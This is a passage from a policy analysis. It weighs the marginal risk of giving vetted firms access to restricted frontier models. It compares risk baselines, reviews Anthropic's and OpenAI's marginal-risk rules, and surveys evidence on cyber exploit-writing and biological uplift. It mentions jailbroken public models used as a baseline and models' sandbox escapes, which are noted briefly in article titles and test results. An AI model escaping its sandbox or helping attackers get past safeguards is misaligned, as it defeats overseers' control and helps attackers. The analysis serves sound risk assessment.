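This baseline mainly shortens the period in which the firm's access adds risk. If a comparable model will be on sale in three months, the access can add risk for only that long. If the chance of a leak is the same each month, cutting the period from six months to three halves the added harm from $150,000 to $75,000.

OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. It wants governments and AI companies to put advanced models into defenders' hands before the same offensive abilities become widespread. This argument assumes a short lead, which OpenAI's own progress gives some reason to expect. On September 1, 2026, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold for hacking.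 OpenAI defines this as being able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

But another leading company took five months to have such a model, whereas the capability lead lasts until the public can use the capability. OpenAI planned stronger safeguards for Astra's release. If they work, criminals will get little from Astra, and the lead will continue until the safeguards fail or somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

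Release dates can also slip. Constantin reported that by August, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. A company that grants access today because it expects a rival to release something similar in March is relying on a forecast of the rival's schedule.

Treating an early attack as one that would have happened anyway also ignores that defenders can use the intervening months to fix their software. An attack that works in the second month may fail in the eighth because the vulnerability has been patched.

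### The same grant under each baseline

The table applies all five to the invented example. In every row, the group has a 16 percent chance of success with the restricted model and the attack would cost $500 million.

| Baseline | The group's position without the firm's access | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% chance of success | $300,000 |
| Best open-weight model | 8% chance of success | $200,000 |
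| Best public version with known jailbreaks | 10% chance of success | $150,000 |
| Developer's own staff | 10% chance of success, and a 2% chance of getting the restricted model from the developer anyway | $147,000 |
| Rivals' coming releases | 10% chance of success, with a comparable public model after three months instead of six | $75,000 |

A critic can get a figure four times as large as a developer's by choosing a different comparison, without disputing any fact about the model. To decide whether to admit this firm, the developer should compare granting access with what would actually happen if it refused. The group would use the best tool it could get, which in this example is the jailbroken public version. The developer should then shorten the period if it has good evidence of a coming release, and subtract a little for the chance of a leak from its own staff. That gives about $74,000.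 The no-AI figure measures how much danger AI has created altogether.

### When small increases add up

The main objection to marginal reasoning is that it can make the total risk easy to overlook. Suppose each new generation of models raises a criminal's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Each time, the developer compares its model with what is already available, finds an increase of 2 points, and goes ahead. After ten generations the chance has risen by 20 points, although nobody approved an increase that large. Tse and colleagues warn about this problem with successive open releases, each of which may look acceptable by itself.

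Competition makes the problem worse, because a second company can cite the first company's release to justify its own, and the first can then cite the second. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to open. If everyone measures added risk against what is already available, the least careful company has the most influence on the baseline.

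Giving vetted organizations access does not raise the public baseline in this way, as long as nothing leaks. But a developer might first admit a few partners, then many more, then lift some restrictions for everyone, and each step would look modest compared with the one before.

The usual reply is that a developer can combine a marginal test with an absolute limit. Tse and colleagues propose this for open models. They use the marginal comparison to decide how much testing a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most testing, and one well below them would get much less. They also set "red lines" for outcomes that are unacceptable however the model compares with others. If a model crossed one, the developer would suspend the release. Developers would also periodically review whether the accumulated increases in risk call for a different threshold.

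A comparison with the best closed models needs to be paired with a limit that doesn't move as those models improve. Otherwise, a model that would have received the most intensive testing last year may qualify for light treatment this year, even though it is just as dangerous. A fixed comparison date, like Anthropic's 2023, also helps because it captures accumulated risk. If each generation adds 2 points, the tenth would show up as an increase of 20 points rather than 2.

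The reply seems logically right to the extent that somebody keeps the limit. Anthropic's experience is discouraging. Its earlier policy committed it to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to acceptable levels whatever other companies did, but it gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That is a fair description of the problem, but those developers also set the pace when every company reasons this way.

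In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI still thought it better to be honest about the constraints than to keep promises that a company won't follow in practice.

An absolute limit should be easier to keep for vetted access than for developing new models, because a company that stops training may fall behind its rivals. If it turns away one more security firm, it loses a customer and some defensive work but keeps its competitive position.

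### What developers have written into their rules

Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The baseline is therefore mainly other developers' products. Anthropic may use this argument even when it judges industry-wide risk to be high, but it must then use its periodic Risk Reports to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgment, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

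If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust, an oversight body, can also demand outside reviews of the reports. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, paraphrased the clause about limited marginal contribution as "because you should see the other guy". The promise makes accumulated risk more visible, but it does not set a level at which Anthropic must stop.

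Anthropic's rule is firmer if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay the model as needed. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its relevant competitors' overall protection if all of them can make a strong safety case.

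OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a section called "Marginal risk", which covers the case where another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming that this has happened, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. OpenAI stated the policy more bluntly in its announcement ("we may adjust our requirements"), and Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

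The last condition prevents two companies that both follow it from repeatedly citing each other to justify weakening their safeguards, because the company with the weaker safeguards could never use the other as a reason to weaken them further. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards, though they would have to keep them stronger than the third company's.

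When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same danger thresholds. This clause is less conspicuous but may matter more often. It is part of the ordinary procedure and does not require the public acknowledgment or the other special conditions. A rival's release can therefore influence a decision before OpenAI formally lowers any requirement.

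These rules may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin reported that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

Neither company wrote its marginal-risk clause with vetted access in mind. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover its public models and certain models that it uses internally, but the rules on their scope do not mention models that only outside partners can use. None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, although hacking is the main reason Anthropic restricts Mythos. OpenAI comes closer because it lists "Trust-based Access" among the safeguards a developer might rely on. To rely on this safeguard, OpenAI has to argue that the people who get the model will not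 use it to cause severe harm. This amounts to claiming that p in the calculation is small, which requires evidence about those people and their security that a comparison with a rival's model cannot provide.

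## How far does restricted cyber capability exceed what attackers already have?

The uplift in that calculation, s₁ − s₀, depends on which part of an attack the attacker needs help with. They may first have to find a flaw in software, and then they need an exploit for it. A working exploit often gives access to only one machine, so in a serious intrusion the attacker goes on to obtain passwords and move through other computers until they control something valuable. Many attackers skip the search and use flaws that the vendor has already published and patched, because many customers are slow to install the patch.

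In April 2026, Mythos Preview's lead was widest in writing exploits and narrower in carrying out complete intrusions. Its lead in finding flaws is still hard to measure.

### Writing exploits

In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview scored 84 percent and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, scored 15.2 percent. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 had earlier found ways to crash Firefox 147, and Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories. Anthropic gave each model the full set, told it which category to start from, and ran five attempts per category, or 250 in total. A model earned full marks for running code of its own choosing and copying a secret to another directory, and half marks for a controlled crash. The test targeted Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's other layers of defense, including the process sandbox, which limits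 the damage a compromised page can do.

The 84 percent includes partial successes. Anthropic reported in a technical post that 181 of the 250 attempts produced working exploits and 29 achieved partial control. The rate of full success was therefore 72.4 percent, which matches the chart value in *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card's cyber chapter. Most of Opus 4.6's 15.2 percent is probably partial success as well, since that model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts in Anthropic's original exercise.

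Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control in 85.2 percent of attempts, but full control in only 4.4 percent. So the 72.4 percent means that the model could reliably pick out and exploit the two most useful bugs available, not that it could exploit 72 percent of the flaws in a browser. That may be enough for an attacker, who often needs only one working exploit.

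Two academic benchmarks that appeared soon afterwards use many more flaws. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and leaves the standard defenses on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41, which in a browser is like taking over one tab. No other model managed it even once with the same setup. (Another entry on the leaderboard managed two, with proprietary software around the model.)

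ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in widely used programs, including Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel. Given two hours per flaw and with the defenses turned off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Including attacks that used a different flaw from the one assigned raises the totals to 226 and 36.

Cheng and colleagues published these results for Anthropic, which also ran the Claude models in both benchmarks. However, the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts, and government testers later got a very similar score from the leading US models as a group.

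All of these tests give the model a known flaw, which is a fairly realistic imitation of a criminal who reads about a new patch and races to attack customers who haven't installed it. Cheng and colleagues also ran a test in which the model had to find the flaw itself. It used 12 smart contracts, which are small programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and the model had to steal the money from each one in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best Claude model, a much smaller lead than 157 to 15.

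### Running a whole intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks in a separate set of puzzles that each test a particular skill. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

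The simulation is easier than a real network. Nobody is defending it, and setting off alarms does not count against the model. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems without help, but said it could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

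Other outside testers reached similar conclusions, according to Anthropic's summary of their results in the system card. An early version of the model completed a corporate network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox.

Within weeks, a public model seemed to have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. It averaged 71.4 percent on expert tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview in the same comparison. If these results were conclusive, Anthropic's partners would have received little more than an ordinary OpenAI customer could get, apart from looser safeguards.

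Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces the confusion to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that went to partners on April 7 was much stronger. Mythos Preview had failed its first evaluation on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network. The April version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model still scored zero.

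### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI published its review on June 11, two days after the launch of Mythos 5. To compare models that had taken different tests, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, then fitted a straight line to the progress of leading models since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview scored as high as the line predicts for a model released about seven months later (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead of the line (interval 1 to 5 months).

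Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, but GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend, so the gap between the two models is worth about four months of ordinary progress, and the intervals overlap. The index also mostly measures exploit writing. Some of its older tests could no longer distinguish the best models. For example, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in Anthropic's testing. The result therefore depends a lot on the new, harder benchmarks, on which Mythos Preview did best.

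Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at the serious flaws that 21 organizations reported in the public register of software flaws. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too, because of Anthropic's usage credits and a similar effort by OpenAI. If companies had spent the same money running older models over the same code, they might have found many of the same flaws. The same doubt applies to Mozilla's results. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

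The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a free data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. That is plausible, but one program is weak evidence, since even a much better tool would have found little if curl had few flaws left.

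A private Anthropic test comes closer to a controlled comparison because the models search the same code. Anthropic runs each model on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and grades the worst crash on a scale of one to five. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Mythos Preview reached the top grade, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once and never went higher. But the grade depends on both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so some of the difference must come from exploit writing.

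Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit writing but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. It thought that advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. For a security team with thousands of reports to read, this may be more useful than a longer list of suspected flaws. It also saves attackers time they would otherwise spend checking false leads.

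### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Within days of the April announcement, the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, took flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to eight small models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted the most prominent flaw, a 17-year-old hole in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. AISLE builds its own system for finding flaws, so Fort has a commercial reason to argue that the system matters more than the model.

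*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models received detailed context, including which parts of the code to examine, so they did not have to do the searching themselves. Fort had disclosed this and had said that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

Showing a model only the function that contains a flaw makes the flaw much easier to find. The model just has to decide whether that function is flawed, and the answer is probably yes, because people rarely ask about a function unless something is wrong with it. In a whole operating system, nearly every function is fine, so the model has to find the flawed one without raising false alarms about the rest. It may also need to follow data through several files to see whether an outsider can reach the flaw.

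After a reader reported that one of the small models still flagged the FreeBSD flaw after FreeBSD had fixed it, Fort soon tested whether models could tell the repaired code from the original. He gave six models both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the experiment, compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding the needle in a haystack.

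The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files. Suppose that ten of them contain a serious flaw and that a model always catches those ten but also flags two in three harmless files. It would produce about 23,000 false warnings, or roughly 2,300 for each real one, which is more than anyone would check. This rough estimate probably overstates the problem, because most harmless files look less like vulnerable code than a patched function does. But even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 350 false warnings alongside the ten real ones.

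Fort responded with a better experiment in *System Over Model*. AISLE wrote a simple scanner that feeds every file to a cheap model, asks it to look for flaws, and then has it question its findings over several rounds. AISLE first gave six models, three of them open-weight, the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, without telling them where to look. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the patched file. So the software around the model fixed much of the false-alarm problem, at least for this flaw.

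AISLE then ran the scanner, with OpenAI's smallest model, over the entire FreeBSD kernel. The scan took ten hours and turned up hundreds of suspected flaws. The team ranked them, reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total.

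This is good evidence that cheap models can find real flaws in a large codebase, which the first experiment could not show. It doesn't show that they find as many flaws as Mythos Preview, or flaws as serious. AISLE didn't say how many of the top-ranked reports were false, and nobody knows how many flaws the scanner missed. The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had previously found in OpenSSL, an encryption library. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later counted three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, but the two teams had different budgets and software.

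The results were different for exploits. In the first experiment, the small models could discuss sensibly whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but none came up with the method Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. He agreed that a model like Mythos is ahead in the creative step of devising an exploit, though he expected the gap to narrow if the small models had proper tools.

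A leaked account adds less to an attacker's ability to find flaws than Anthropic's announcement might suggest, because a patient attacker can already run cheap models over any open-source code. It would mainly help attackers turn the flaws they find into working exploits.

### Newer models

The evidence above concerns a model from April. On CyScenarioBench, which measures the share of attempts that complete an attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent and Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent in November, more than twice either figure, though the scores are comparable only if Anthropic ran the test the same way each time. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest version is also better at finding flaws.

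But public models have improved just as quickly underneath their safeguards. With its cyber safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on the same test, and only classifiers separate Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2. How much restricted access would help an attacker therefore depends mostly on how well those classifiers work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, the classifiers now block fewer harmless requests, but if it is wrong, the public version gives attackers more help than before, and access to Mythos 5.2 adds correspondingly less.

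Attackers who can't get past the classifiers can download an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking, ahead of the previous leader, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, but still well behind the leading US models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

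| Test | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leading US models, July 2026, safeguards off | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to full code execution | 21 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones: average progress | 22 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps | 17 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best models | 1 of 10 |

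The Mythos Preview results for The Last Ones come from AISI's first evaluation, so they may understate the version that partners received. By July, four public closed models had also finished The Last Ones. For attackers who could get around the safeguards, Mythos Preview's lead over public models in complete intrusions had therefore lasted about three months. Mythos Preview still led open-weight models in exploit writing. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 76.2 percent for the leading US models, 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2.

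*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found much the same pattern. Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks on a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing. It also made progress on a harder set that required original research into flaws, but had no verified successes there.

The Decoder suggests a reason for the uneven results. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained very little about exploits. If so, safeguards on public models keep exploit-writing skill out of the open models that copy them, which lengthens the capability lead. But this explanation rests on an accusation, and exploit writing may simply be harder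 to learn.

### The open-weight lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A month before the July report, an AISI official had estimated a lag of 5 to 7 months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

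AISI matches each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Opus 4.6 at every level from beginner to expert, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as November's Opus 4.5, a gap of almost seven months. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try special techniques to get the most out of them.

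How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a February estimate by AISI that the length of hacking tasks leading models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's previous estimate was 8 months. At the faster rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can.

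These lags show how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, not how long open models will take to reach Mythos. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a lag of 4 to 7 months had held for Mythos Preview, an equal open model would have appeared between early August and early November. Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available 6 to 12 months after late May (between late November 2026 and May 2027). By either estimate, the April model's capability lead is over or running out, but access to Mythos 5.2 starts a new one.

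### What this means for different attackers

The tests compare models with one another. They don't measure how much more a person can do with Mythos than with the tools they already have, so any conclusion about real attackers involves some guesswork. The answer also depends on the baseline used for comparison, and the best fit here is an open-weight model or a jailbroken public one.

A novice would probably gain the most from access to a restricted model, at least in exploit writing. The best open model available to someone who cannot write an exploit scores 0 out of 41, whereas a Mythos model could perhaps let them exploit half of a list of published browser flaws without understanding how. The gain is smaller for attacks on a small, badly protected company, because Kimi K3 can sometimes carry out the whole attack alone once it is inside the network. These tests don't cover choosing a worthwhile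 target, getting inside its network or turning the result into money, all of which the novice would still have to do.

A criminal group can make up for a weaker model with patience. If Kimi K3 completes an attack like The Last Ones one time in ten, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. AISI put the cost of a full run at about $46 for GLM-5.2, so seven runs at that price would cost about $320. On a network without defenders, the gap between 1 in 10 and 7 in 10 is therefore mostly a small difference in cost. On a network with defenders, the first failed attempt may raise the alarm, and reliability becomes far more valuable. (One success in ten is also a very uncertain estimate. The true rate could easily be 2 percent or 30 percent.)

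Exploits would matter more to such a group. Even with patient use, open models have not yet produced a full exploit on ExploitBench, and a group without a specialist has to buy exploits or wait for someone to publish them. With a Mythos model, the group could attack soon after a vendor releases a patch, before most customers have installed it. Epoch AI expects that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. One leaked account would have a narrower effect, but a capable group could still do a lot of damage with it in a few weeks.

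A state with a serious hacking program already employs people who can find flaws and write exploits, and it can buy what it lacks. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview about as good as elite security researchers and said it had not found any new kinds of flaw. The model would therefore probably help a state only slightly against any one target, and most of the benefit would be in speed and volume. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that state-level attackers were already using AI for partly autonomous attacks before Mythos appeared.

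Limited evidence suggests that Mythos can sometimes go beyond what specialists would attempt. In one ExploitBench case, it carried out a plan that two experts had privately considered and dropped as too complicated. It also produced an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones were unreliable. Reliability matters to a state that may get only one chance at a well-guarded target. But states keep their own tools secret, so outsiders can't say how often Mythos would outperform those tools.

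## How much could restricted biological capability add?

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated company network, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Researchers instead rely on the controlled comparisons described earlier, in which the control group has only the internet or an older model. Participants may be given written tasks, such as answering hard virology questions or drafting a plan, or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Written tests are cheaper to run, but a person who can write a good plan can't necessarily carry it out.

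### On paper and in the laboratory

The best-known early studies assessed written work and found little benefit from using the models. In 2024 the research institute RAND compared teams that planned a hypothetical attack with and without a language model, and found no significant difference between their plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with biology experts and students that year. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI develops early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, their answers were slightly more accurate with the model than with the internet alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

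Models have improved a lot since then. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was worried about "novice uplift", meaning help that would let people with little scientific training do dangerous work.

Novice uplift on written tasks is now large. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial that gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the task sets without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three.

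The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The question-and-answer tests also relied on just ten of the novices, who each answered many questions. But the trial may understate what the models could do, since they often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Almost 90 percent of participants said safeguards had given them little trouble.

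*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result in the laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in an equipped laboratory with no instruction except safety training. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The main measure was whether participants could complete three tasks, done with a harmless virus, that together resemble producing a virus.

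Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

This result isn't good evidence that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The share of people who reached a step was also higher with models for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

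The two trials' results differed partly because novices could not tell when a model was wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and people who used the models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a physical skill by watching someone do it.

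The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. It was harder in other ways, because the models are now more than a year old and many participants used them poorly. For example, two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

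Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it, as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. One determined man's success doesn't show how many others would succeed, but the laboratory trial gives their argument some support. Five novices with no AI and no teacher completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge stops most people but not everyone.

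### What Anthropic found in its restricted models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon. The higher one, described earlier, covers new weapons and depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic already treats its recent models as over the lower threshold, so the debate about Mythos mostly concerns the higher one.

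Mythos Preview fell short of it. *Section 2*, an online summary of the biology chapter in the model's system card, describes a trial in which people used different models to write a virology plan. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete plan. The older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than Opus 4.6, which suggests that the trial's results vary a good deal by chance.

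Anthropic tested Mythos 5 by pairing each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and giving each pair 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

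Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished the task without the model.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, written tasks | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
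| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Anthropic, crop exercise with Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Three teams on each side |
| Anthropic, crop exercise with Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead | Two specialist teams and three generalist teams |

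Results were less impressive when the task was to plan a catastrophe. Five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to develop scenarios for a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Biology experts who tried Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet given a model the top score. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields.

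Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near but below the higher threshold. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it would carry out a plan even after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic still thought it could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". It judged Mythos 5.1 to be modestly more capable, with the same main weaknesses. *CB Threat Models* records that Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised that rating to low for Mythos 5.

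A model that makes a weapons team much faster without replacing anyone adds risk but stays below a threshold defined by replacement. Zvi made a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August. He worried that Anthropic's new wording covers only substitution for scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below the higher threshold. But it notes that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological risk, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to study other risks. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says these evaluations have drifted from formal tests toward "vibe checks" because the models keep passing the tests. Expert judgment may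 be the best evidence left, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

### How far ahead of the alternatives?

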